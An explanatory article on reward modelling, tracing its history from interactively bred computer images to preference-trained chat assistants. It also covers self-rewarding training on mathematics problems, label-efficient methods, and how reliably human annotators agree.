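# Learning a model of what people like from their reactions, and what a self-running system still needs people for

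## The loop: a system makes items, people react, and a model learns to predict the reactions

Reward modelling is a machine-learning technique for programs whose products have no agreed measure of quality. People react to some of the products, and a second program learns from those reactions to predict how much people will like products that nobody has seen yet. Developers use it to train chat assistants and image generators, and researchers tried an early form of it on computer-bred pictures in the 1990s. It matters most for self-running systems, which generate, judge and learn from their own products without a person acting at each step. Such a system may write melodies, propose theorems or answer questions, and it usually produces far more than anyone wants to keep.

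The generator is the part of the system that produces items, such as images, answers, clips of a simulated robot moving, or theorems. A reaction is any response by a person to an item that somebody then uses as data, such as a rating, a click, an emoji, or a choice between two items (a comparison). The reward model, which some authors call a preference model, gives each item a score. Developers fit it to the reactions so that the score predicts how much people will like the item.

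Suppose a program composes short melodies. Its generator produces a few hundred, and listeners hear them without knowing the settings used to make them. The listeners send back reactions, such as preferring the fourth melody to the ninth. A developer stores each reaction with the melodies it refers to, because a reaction is useless as data without its item, and fits the reward model to these records. The generator can then send the reward model thousands of melodies an hour and get back a single number for each. That number contains much less information than the listener could have given. She may have disliked the ending or heard a similar tune that morning, but if she only made a choice, the data includes neither reason.

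The developer can then use the scores to choose among items or to train the generator. In the first case, the program composes fifty melodies and keeps only the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the generator, so later batches will be no better on average. In the second case, the developer changes the generator so that it produces high-scoring melodies more often, which improves every later batch if the scores are right. But the changed generator starts to compose melodies unlike the ones the listeners heard, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. The usual remedy is to play some of the new melodies to people, collect their reactions and fit the reward model again.

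### Sims's pictures, with a person at every step

An early, clear example of the loop had no reward model. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Karl Sims, 1991) described a system in which a person bred images by selecting the ones they liked. Sims, who worked at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, took the idea partly from Richard Dawkins, whose 1980s program let a user breed branching figures called biomorphs by picking which ones survived.

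Each image in Sims's system came from a short formula, written as a nested expression in the programming language Lisp. The computer evaluated the formula at every point in the picture, using the point's horizontal and vertical position to calculate its colour. Formulas could include arithmetic, sines and cosines, random noise, blurs and fractal patterns. A formula of only five or six lines could produce a fairly complex picture.

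Breeding began with a grid of pictures that the computer had made from random formulas, and the user picked one or two. The computer then copied the formulas behind the chosen pictures with random changes. It changed a number slightly, swapped one function for another, duplicated a piece of the formula somewhere else, or replaced a whole branch with a new random one. If the user had picked two parents, it could also combine parts of both. The offspring filled the next grid, and the user picked again. Sims made random changes slightly more likely to shrink a formula than to enlarge it, so formulas grew mainly when the user favoured the pictures that larger ones produced.

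Genetic algorithms, the search methods Sims borrowed from, normally use a formula to calculate each candidate's fitness. Sims explained that he knew of no good way to calculate whether an image succeeds visually, so the user supplied the fitness by looking. Genetic algorithms usually work with a population of 100 to 1,000 or more, but Sims used 20 to 40 pictures, partly because a screen holds no more and partly because he was not after a single best solution. Success was a matter of opinion, so many different pictures might be worth stopping at. Interesting images often took at least 10 to 40 generations. A user who went through 40 grids of 40 pictures would have seen 1,600 pictures and made between 40 and 80 picks.

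The user did not have to explain any of those picks. Some users chose whatever came closest to a goal they had in mind, and others followed what looked interesting. According to Sims, they usually stopped trying to understand why a formula produced a particular picture. *Evolving Line Drawings* (1993) describes a system that divides the work in much the same way, in which the user selects one drawing to mutate or two to mate and the computer does the rest. Reactions are appealing as data in large part because most people can say which of two pictures they prefer, even though very few could write down the rule behind their choice.

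Sims's system made one judgement without the user. Long formulas could take so long to compute that the grid stopped being interactive, so the program estimated the running time of each new formula and discarded the slow ones before anybody saw them. This is an internal criterion, a rule by which a system scores its own items without data from people. It worked because a computer can measure a formula's running time, but the program still relied entirely on the user to judge whether a picture was any good.

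Sims's system had the loop's generator, items and reactions, but no model learned from the reactions. A user's pick, like a score in later systems, both marked a picture as worth keeping and steered the next grid. Users could save formulas and breed from them later, but each new session still relied on a user's judgement. One of Sims's ideas for future work was to save and analyse the choices people made over many evolutions. He called it a difficult challenge to build a system that could generalise from such data about what makes an image succeed and then generate new images to match.

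### Replacing the user with a network

The practical reason to take up that challenge was that people are slow and get bored. Galanter (2009), in *Truth to Process*, called this a "fitness bottleneck". A computer can generate pictures faster than an artist can judge them, usually by orders of magnitude, and the artist's judgement becomes inconsistent as they tire. He compared interactive evolution to the Mechanical Turk, the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. *Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics* (2020) still gives user fatigue and small populations as the limits of the interactive method.

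One way to reduce the bottleneck is to make it easier for people to react. Galanter mentions a later system by Sims, *Galapagos*, which used the time an observer spent looking at an image as its fitness, and Scott Draves's *Electric Sheep*, a screen saver that gathered evaluations from users of the thousands of computers displaying it. Both systems still need people to look at the images being evaluated.

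Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, tried the more radical approach of learning the user's preferences and letting evolution continue without the user. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University and had issued a technical report, *Simulating User's Preferences*, in October 1993. Their plan has all the parts of the modern loop. A user breeds pictures interactively, as in Sims's work, and the system records the user's choices. A neural network (a program of simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training) learns from that record. The network then rates the pictures' fitness in place of the user, and evolution continues, ideally producing pictures similar to those the user would have bred by hand.

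Baluja and colleagues tested five network architectures (ways of arranging the units and connections) and reported shortcomings as well as successes. Norton, Heath and Ventura, in *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, later called the outcome "minimal success". By their account, Baluja and colleagues labelled the images that the user selected in each generation as positive examples, and gave the network every pixel of each image as input. They add that Baluja and colleagues themselves noted the difficulty of having an enormous input and few examples.

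A picture of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 pixels, each with its own colour, but a long session at the rates Sims described yields only a few dozen picks. With so many inputs and so few examples, a network can find countless patterns that fit the picks exactly, and most of them have nothing to do with the user's taste. Each pick also gives little information. When a user picks one picture from a grid of twenty, the other nineteen may include a close second and several that she hated, but the system records them all the same way.

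Norton and colleagues built their own system, DARCI, partly in answer to this. DARCI alters photographs and paintings to fit an adjective such as "gloomy", and visitors to a website supply the data by typing adjectives for pictures. Visitors can also flag adjectives that the system has wrongly attached to a picture, which gives the training data clear negatives. The networks take as input 102 measured features of each image, covering colour, light, texture and shape, rather than raw pixels. Each word sense with at least fifteen positive examples gets its own network. At the time of writing there were 211 networks, with an average of just over 33 positive examples each, which is still very little. DARCI predicts how people would describe a picture, not whether they would like it, but it has the structure of a reward model guiding a generator. The networks supply only half of the fitness score.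 The other half comes from an internal criterion that penalises a picture for being too close to the original or too far from it.

A system can also keep retraining its model without any reactions from people. In *Breaking the Mould*, Correia, Machado and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell famous artworks from images that their own system had evolved, and used the network's output as fitness. After each round of thirty evolutionary runs, they added the new images to the set of the system's own work and retrained the network, which pushed the next round towards a different style. People's only contribution was the artworks, which served as reference data (data from outside the loop). Correia and colleagues point out that an image can score highly either by resembling the artworks or by being unlike anything in either set. An image that scores highly for being different may not please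 anyone. The researchers deliberately left out reactions. They reject interactive evolution for their purpose because they do not consider a system that depends on a user to be an autonomous artist.

### The machinery of present-day loops

Baluja and colleagues trained their network by supervised learning, the method also used to train reward models today. The developer gives a program many examples, each paired with the answer it should produce, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. Training has succeeded if the program also does well on examples it has not seen. For a reward model, each example is an item or a pair of items, and the answer is what the person did. Success depends heavily on new items being similar to the old ones, which a generator that is still being trained does not guarantee.

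In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with a high reward become more likely. It doesn't need to be shown correct answers. Here the program is the generator (researchers in reinforcement learning call it the policy), the action is producing an item, and the reward model supplies the reward. Training can take a very large number of items, far more than a user could rate, so the reward model rates them in her place. Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, whereas Sims's program made its random changes in the same way from the first grid to the last, and only the parents improved.

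When the items are text, developers usually start with a pretrained language model, a large neural network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of writing. The correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. The model can write by predicting one fragment after another, so a developer can use it as the generator. Predicting what people have written is a different task from producing what a reader would like, so developers also use people's reactions. They often build the reward model from a pretrained network as well. Baluja and colleagues' network had to learn what matters in a picture from a few dozen choices. Pretraining eases this problem for text because the network learns a great deal about text before it is trained on any reactions.

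Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A generator gives some probability to every answer it might write, and training shifts those probabilities. Developers estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the trained generator and averaging the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is than it was under the original generator. The divergence is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the generator favours answers it would rarely have produced before. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the divergence. This keeps the generator close to the kind of text it started with, where the reward model's scores are more likely to be right.

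### From bred pictures to chat assistants

About three decades separate Sims's work from present systems. Interactive evolution relied on a person at every generation, and attempts to model that person's taste, from Baluja and colleagues onwards, had limited data and mixed results. In 2009 Galanter still called automatic aesthetic evaluation an unsolved problem. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of short video clips. OpenAI researchers applied the approach to a pretrained language model in 2019, and by 2022 it was part of the training of InstructGPT and ChatGPT, with people comparing whole answers. Developers have since added other sources of reward. Where a program can check an answer, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a test, the check can supply the reward. For other tasks, some developers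 use AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace human reactions. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined these kinds of reward for R1, released in January 2025. Rules checked the answers to mathematics and coding problems, and reward models fitted to preferences scored responses to more general requests.

Checkable answers and AI feedback seem to leave people a smaller part in the loop than they had with Sims's grid. How small that part can get depends on why a system that can measure so much about its own items still needs people, what a reward model learns from their reactions, and how often developers must ask people again after the generator changes.

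## Why a system cannot work out by itself what people like

A program that composes melodies can measure many things about each one, such as its number of notes, its similarity to everything the program has composed before, and its probability under the program's own generator. The program can use any of these measurements as an internal criterion and train itself to score well on it without asking anyone. The usual objection is that such a criterion would be arbitrary, but "arbitrary" can mean several things, and each claim needs different evidence.

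### What "arbitrary" means

The broadest form of the claim is that any scoring rule can be paired with any generator. If a program can compute a score for each melody, it can just as easily compute the negative of that score. The same reinforcement learning algorithm will run on either, and a developer who swaps one for the other gets a program that composes the tunes the first one avoided. Skill at producing melodies therefore doesn't determine which melodies a program will keep. This argument shows only what is possible, not which rules real training produces.

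A narrower claim is that the rule a trained system learns depends on where it started, because its initial random settings, training data and early outputs can all affect the result. Two copies of the melody program could learn different rules, even though nobody intended either. Experiments would have to measure how strong this dependence is.

Computing an internal criterion adds no new facts about people, which is the important claim for reward modelling. Even a very well-justified rule, one that follows from a deep principle and comes out the same from every starting point, might contain nothing about whether a particular listener likes minor keys.

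### The information argument

Information theory makes this last claim exact. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information if both answers were equally likely.

Let H stand for what people like, and S₀ for the complete state of the system at the moment it stops receiving anything from outside, including its stored data. Let R be the system's internal randomness, such as the output of a random number generator, which has nothing to do with H or S₀. Every later state Sₜ is then some function of S₀ and R, and it follows that

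I(H; Sₜ) ≤ I(H; S₀, R) = I(H; S₀).

The first step is the data-processing inequality, the standard theorem that computing something from data cannot add information about anything outside the data. The second step holds because R is unrelated to people's preferences. So the system's information about what people like can only stay the same or fall, even if the system breeds a million pictures, holds debates between copies of itself or retrains itself every night.

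Suppose a listener prefers either major or minor melodies, and a program has no evidence about which, so each has probability 1/2. The program composes ten thousand melodies, some major and some minor, ranks them by some internal criterion and retrains itself on the best. Its chance of guessing her preference is still 1/2, because it would have done exactly the same things if she had the opposite taste.

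Now the program plays her one melody in each key and she picks one. People misclick and have odd moods, so suppose her pick matches her real preference 80% of the time, which means the program is right 80% of the time if it guesses whatever she picked. It started with 1 bit of uncertainty, and −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits remain, so her pick gave it about 0.28 bits of information. A second pick with an independent error brings the total to about 0.46 bits. The program's best guess is still right only 80% of the time, because two picks that disagree leave it with 1 bit of uncertainty again. A third pick raises its accuracy to about 90%.

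The theorem applies only while the system receives nothing from outside. It stops applying once any reaction comes in, including people's choices of which generated pictures go into the next round of training. The theorem also limits how much information a system has, but not how well the system uses it. If the program's disk holds an old letter in which the listener mentions her favourite song, the program could analyse the letter and improve its guess without asking her anything.

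A system cannot work out from the notes alone whether a listener will like a melody, because two listeners can disagree about the same one. Mathematics is different because a problem such as a sum already contains all the information needed to compute the answer.

### What pretrained models start with

The ceiling in the theorem is I(H; S₀), the information present at the start, which may be high for a pretrained language model. People review films, complain about restaurants and explain why they dislike certain songs. A network pretrained on such writing has a lot of information about common tastes before a developer collects any reactions. This is a serious argument against the need for fresh feedback, and projects such as OMNI already use language models to judge which tasks people would find interesting. But the information still came from people. It also covers people in general, or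 at least the ones who write, much better than it covers any one listener, and the writing predates any new kind of item that a generator produces.

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) tested what pretrained models do when they run in a loop without a person. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew a picture from a text prompt. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture, and the generator drew a new picture from the description. The researchers began with 100 prompts that a search program had made as different as it could. They ran each prompt for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures, which set how much randomness went into LLaVA's wording, for a total of 700 runs.

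The pictures drifted from their original subjects. One run started with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal, passed through people reading in a library and ended with a luxurious red room. When the researchers grouped the final descriptions of all 700 runs by similarity, they got the best fit with 12 groups, among them lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. They call the result "visual elevator music". Similar motifs came up when they tried all 16 pairings of four image generators with four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for about 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed between rounds, and the choice of image generator for 0.2%.

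The data-processing inequality applies to this loop because the models' settings were fixed and each round passed on only a picture or a description. Information about the original prompt could therefore only stay the same or shrink. The inequality does not predict which motifs, such as lighthouses, the pictures will end up showing. According to Scimex's news item on the study, *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze attributes the motifs largely to the training images, whose common denominator is what people take pictures of. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, according to the same item, the pictures sometimes switched to a different generic motif after several hundred rounds.

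The count of 12 groups is somewhat uncertain, because the grouping method sorts any collection into groups and the researchers chose how many with a rule of thumb. When they applied the same procedure to the runs at each temperature separately, they got 15 to 20 groups, more than for all the runs together.

A bigger limitation is that neither model scored or rejected pictures, although the paper's discussion describes the systems as judging their own work. The experiment is good evidence that a closed loop drifts towards the kinds of pictures its training data favours, but it cannot show what would happen in a loop with a sensible internal criterion. Nobody asked viewers what they thought of the final pictures, and many people may like a stormy lighthouse. If Hintze is right about the cause, the motifs are a crude average of what people photograph, which is at least some information about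 people.

### Criteria with a reason behind them

Some internal criteria are much better founded than counting notes. The best known is probably compression progress, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed as an account of curiosity and beauty. A system keeps a record of what it has observed and uses a compressor to store it in fewer bits by exploiting regularities. When the compressor learns a new regularity, the record shrinks from C₁ bits to C₂ bits, and the system receives a reward equal to the saving, C₁ − C₂.

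Suppose a new melody takes 1,000 bits to store, but only 700 once the system has learned that the second half repeats the first half a few notes higher. The reward is the 300 bits saved. Random noise gives no reward because it has no regularity to learn, and neither does a tune the system has fully learned, because no further saving is possible. The system therefore seeks out items with patterns it can learn but hasn't yet, and moves on once it has learned them.

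This is a good reply to the objection that any rule would do as well as any other. Nobody has to list what counts as good, and the same quantity works for melodies, pictures and theorems. There is also a reason to choose it over its negative, since a system rewarded for compressing worse would get worse at predicting everything. The scores still depend on the starting point, because the saving depends on the compressor and on what the system has observed so far.

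Schmidhuber's stronger claim is that human curiosity and the sense of beauty work in this way too. If he is right, a program could predict some of what people enjoy by computing what they would find learnable. But it could do so only because its developer had built in a fact about people, that they enjoy patterns they are just about to learn. The program would also need to find out what each listener has already heard, because a song that is new to the program and earns it a large reward may be one the listener is tired of.

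Jennings (2008) considers internal standards in *Developing Creativity* because of a different worry, that a creative program might be only an extension of its programmer. Jennings proposes that a system has creative autonomy if it can evaluate a work without consulting anyone at that moment, can change its standards without anyone telling it when or how, and does neither purely at random. Jennings argues that this autonomy requires contact with other creators and critics, as it does for human artists, whereas Correia and colleagues kept users out of their system for the sake of autonomy.

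In Jennings's sketch, the program keeps an estimate of each critic's taste, another of the typical critic's taste, and a set of its own standards, which starts empty. It corrects an estimate whenever a critic's verdict differs from it. At first its own verdicts blend the critics' verdicts, giving more weight to critics for whom it has a higher "affinity" score. The program also stores past works that earned unexpectedly high praise, and a built-in rule stops their average rating from dropping sharply. If a critic with a high affinity score then condemns a work very similar to a stored one, the program must lower its estimate of how much that critic likes such works. This would lower the stored work's rating, so the program adds a standard of its own to keep the rating up.

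Jennings thinks this would fail with a single critic, who could manipulate the program's standards until they became a distorted reflection of the critic's own. With several critics, many small changes would interact in ways that no single critic could control. Jennings does not test the design and says the claim needs much empirical work.

The design is compatible with the information argument, because the critics' verdicts come from outside and the program gets better at predicting them. It also separates the program's estimates of its critics from the program's own standards, which are easy to confuse with each other. The estimates correspond to a reward model. The standards might be interesting and even admirable, but the further they move from the critics' verdicts, the worse they predict what anybody will like.

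### Rewards from a model's own answers

The most extensive evidence on systems that reward themselves comes from language models solving mathematics problems. Self-reward should be easier there than in learning what people like, because the correct answer follows from the problem. The methods use no people and no answer key. In the most common one, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program treats the most frequent final answer as correct and rewards the solutions that reach it. Other methods reward solutions in which the model gave high probability to each piece of text it wrote.

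*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how this training changes p, the probability that the model gives to its majority answer. An update carried through to its optimum multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If β = 1 and p starts at 40%, three such updates raise it to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training also raises p, but in smaller steps.

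He and colleagues' theorem covers the whole training process. If the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more probable, its probability approaches 1 and the probability of every other answer approaches 0. This requires that the updates don't shrink too fast, since otherwise the probability could keep rising but level off below 1. The starting model determines where training ends, and the calculation doesn't consider whether the answer is correct. The researchers call this process sharpening and extend the analysis to the confidence-based rewards.

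In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first the majority-vote reward worked as well as training on the true answers, and sometimes better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers varied four training settings across five kinds of self-generated reward, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The failures differed by reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability, and rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetitive text.

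They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. For 22 of them, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong and only became more probable. The top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

A model's average score can rise while its accuracy falls on many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained on their own majority votes. Of these problems, 44.5% were solvable before training and stayed so, 0.7% went from unsolvable to solved, and 21.6% were solvable at first and then lost accuracy. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, lost accuracy on 53.8% of one benchmark's problems, although its overall score there rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B, lost accuracy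 on only 0.8%, largely because it was right about most problems from the start.

### When a model's votes track the truth

These results are consistent with the idea that a majority vote can only return the model's existing answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) argues that this explanation is mistaken to consider each problem separately. Training adds up the effects of a whole batch of problems, 256 in the paper's main runs, and makes one change to parameters that all the problems share. In the paper's measurements, a problem's own label contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm to its own problem, and matters only if many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

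Wilson and colleagues compared the average update from majority votes with the average update from true answers. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models. The updates from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and cancelled out.

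They then deliberately flipped 20% of the true labels. Flipping them at random left the cosine at about 1, but flipping them by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29. When the length rule flipped 31%, the update turned slightly away from the right direction. A shared pattern in the errors therefore matters much more than their number.

This also lets a model improve on problems whose majority answer was wrong. Of 66 hard test problems that the model's majority vote got wrong at first, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of self-rewarded training on other problems, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the correct answers follow from the problems, and the model can use abilities strengthened by training on one problem to solve another.

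Training on true answers still gave better results in the end. On a benchmark of 500 problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer from 0.747 to 0.772, while training on true answers raised it to 0.845. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where misconceptions are widespread, or where training returns to the same problems until the errors add up. Such repetition may partly explain why their results differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who trained repeatedly on the problems they tested.

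Mistakes about taste seem more likely to be shared across items. If a model's scores wrongly favour long answers or minor keys, they do so for every item, and a larger batch won't average out the error. None of these studies measured this effect for what people like, but Wilson and colleagues found that rewards favouring one kind of response everywhere fell measurably short even in mathematics.

The number of problems matters as well. He and colleagues found that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more always ended in collapse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simplified model in which each problem has two possible answers and the system samples three. If p is the probability of one answer, the average push towards it is

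F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is zero at p = 1/2, grows until p reaches about 0.79 and then fades. While problems are below that level, anything that nudges all their answers the same way, such as a bias towards one particular number, makes the next push in that direction stronger. Parameters that all N problems share collect this push from every problem at once, whereas parameters specific to one problem get only 1/N of the training. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle and the shared bias has longer to grow. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

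N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F₀]),

where δ is the size of the initial random bias, λ is the strength of the shared parameters, F₀ is the push at the starting level of confidence and F\* is its maximum. In one set of simulations, with λ = 0.1 and every problem starting at about 62% for its favoured answer, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, the system ended up giving the same answer to everything.

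If every problem starts above 79%, the simplified model never collapses, however long training goes on. But in those simulations the system's answer did not change on any problem, so training corrected none of its initial mistakes.

Ding also trained a small Transformer (the type of network behind language models) to compare sums of digits without labels. For one starting network, the theory predicted no collapse, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Ding's best predictor was right in 71% of cases, no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. High initial confidence helps, but a developer can't yet use it to certify that a real network is safe to leave alone.

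### How far a few outside labels go

If a system lacks outside information, a small amount in the right places might be enough. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (May 2026) by obtaining true answers for 20% of the training problems. Their method, CARE, uses two small classifiers. The first estimates whether the model's majority vote on a problem is right, and the votes judged most reliable are used directly for training. For the other problems, the second estimates how much a true answer would change the training signal. CARE requests true answers where the estimated change is largest and drops the remaining problems. Both classifiers learn from the true answers as they arrive, so the evidence on where the model goes wrong also comes from outside.

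The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Majority votes only | 20% true labels, chosen at random | 20% true labels, chosen by CARE | All true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

With CARE, using a fifth of the labels closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority voting and full labelling. On the smallest model, using 40% of the labels worked as well as using all of them. Labelling randomly chosen problems gave almost no benefit, and on two of the three models it did slightly worse than using no labels.

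CARE's advantage comes partly from discarding bad votes, not only from the labels. In the random condition, the unlabelled 80% of problems kept their majority votes, right or wrong. Performance improved when Wang and colleagues removed those problems and trained on the labelled fifth alone.

These proportions may not apply to taste. A correct answer settles a mathematics problem for good, but a listener's pick provided 0.28 bits in the earlier example and gives little information about the next listener. CARE also depends on a model that already solves many problems correctly and on classifiers that can identify which ones. A melody program with no information about its audience has no reliable votes to keep, so it has to rely more on people's first reactions.

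## Collecting reactions: what to ask, which items to show, and when

A developer who wants listeners' reactions to a program's melodies first has to decide what to ask for. Listeners could rate each melody out of five, pick the better of two, press a thumbs-up button, or just listen while the program records how long they stay. These reactions take different amounts of the listeners' time, and some measure something other than liking.

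### Kinds of reaction

An absolute rating is a score for a single item, usually from 1 to 5. Unlike comparisons, ratings can show that every melody in a batch is bad. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on learning from human feedback, points out that the preferred answer in a comparison may be wrong, just less wrong than the alternative.

Ratings are noisy because people use the scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements both as ratings and as comparisons. Average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 across annotators (people who supply reactions for a dataset). One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in only 10% of ratings, and another in 81%. A 4 may be high praise from one person and ordinary from another, so a reward model fitted to raw ratings partly learns which person rated which item.

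Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges both items by their own standards. In the same study, comparisons had a modest advantage. The correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's was between 0.78 and 0.92 for comparisons, and between 0.71 and 0.87 for ratings. Annotators also differed in how often they called ties. Some never did, one did in 25.7% of cases, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. Developers often let annotators mark how much better one item is, but Lambert notes that they commonly reduce the answer to which item won before they train the reward model.

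How long a comparison takes depends on the items. People can compare two short video clips in a few seconds. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a recent dataset of chatbot answers, annotators had to read two answers and the conversation before them, which together averaged about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words.

When people choose from a larger set, each choice covers more items. The image generator Midjourney shows users several pictures for each request, and according to Lambert, companies with such products use the choices for training. A pick from four pictures counts as three comparisons, since the user preferred that picture to each of the others. The pick doesn't show how the other three rank against each other, which was already a problem with the picks from Sims's grids.

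A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one click, usually on an answer the person wanted anyway. Like a rating, it depends on each person's standards, but it has only two levels. An emoji offers more options but is harder to interpret, because a laughing face may mean a joke worked or the answer was absurd. Both kinds of reaction come only from people who choose to click, and those people may not be typical of everyone who saw the item.

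An edit gives much more detail. If a user rewrites the last line of a poem, the developer learns where the fault was and gets a comparison, because the user presumably prefers the new version to the old one. But editing takes minutes rather than seconds, and many people who can tell that a melody is dull couldn't fix it. People also leave faults alone once the item is good enough for their purpose.

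Collecting facial expressions takes no effort from a viewer who has agreed to be filmed. But the developer needs a second model to interpret them, which adds its own errors. A face also shows emotion rather than liking, so a listener may frown through a sad song she loves.

Clicks and viewing time are the easiest reactions to collect, since people produce them just by using a product, but they are also the most likely to differ from what a person would say if asked.

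### How often annotators agree

Two people who guess at random between two answers will agree half the time. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement among its human annotators on a sample of 300 prompts, and cites 60% to 75% from other work.

Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator finds it independently with probability a. Two annotators then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 80% of the time, each is right about 89% of the time, and if they agree 60% of the time, each is right about 72% of the time. The listener in the earlier example, whose picks matched her real preference 80% of the time, would agree with another such listener 68% of the time, so her error rate was realistic. This calculation counts all disagreement as error, but two annotators may like different things.

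Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. It is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, another dataset. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference or none.

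Other published figures are far higher. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports 0.706 for its ratings of helpfulness, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. The 0.389 for HelpSteer2 is lower partly because it is for the difference between two ratings, which includes the errors in both. The Nvidia team also recruited annotators more carefully for HelpSteer3-Preference, for example by requiring relevant degrees for science questions.

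Much of the gap comes from filtering. For HelpSteer2, the researchers collected up to five annotations per item and kept the three that agreed most. In total, they and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues also kept the three closest annotations, and dropped the item if those were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).

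Suppose five annotators answer −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset shows near agreement that the second answer is better and omits the two annotators who clearly preferred the first. Such filtering removes careless work and gives the reward model cleaner data. But the kappa then measures agreement only among the annotations that were kept, and the items the procedure drops are often the ones on which tastes differ.

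How annotators are recruited can also affect their ratings. Annotators from one of the two vendors for HelpSteer3-Preference mostly rated one response "better", while those from the other mostly gave ratings close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, although the second vendor's prompts may also have been easier.

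### Limited attention

Annotators who agree with each other may all have missed the same thing. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons annotators wrote for their choices. Of these reasons, 90.1% concerned factors close to helpfulness and correctness, 5.9% concerned style, and 1.4% concerned agreement with the user's views. The paper took this as a sign that its guidelines had worked. But people may not know what swayed them, or may leave it out. Lambert lists several influences that annotators are unlikely to write down, including an answer's length, formatting and opening words.

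Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes two reasons why annotators might split evenly on a pair. The two answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that takes effort to notice, such as being free of a false claim that the other states fluently. Xing models the log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities) that an annotator picks the better answer as

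ℓ = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is how much better she would find it after careful thought, β is how much attention she pays, and η covers habits unrelated to quality, such as favouring the longer answer.

If η = 0, an annotator who picks the better answer 80% of the time at β = 1 picks it only 57% of the time at β = 0.2. By Xing's formula, the minimum number of comparisons needed to identify the better answer then rises about 22-fold. If η is large and favors the worse answer, more comparisons from the same tired annotators will only confirm their habit.

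Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Xing examined 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models' answers. If each model had one fixed score, the log odds for A over B and for B over C would add up to the log odds for A over C. Departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the pattern, while chance alone would produce about 2.5%. The excess was statistically significant, but it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Differences between voters or between questions could also have caused it.

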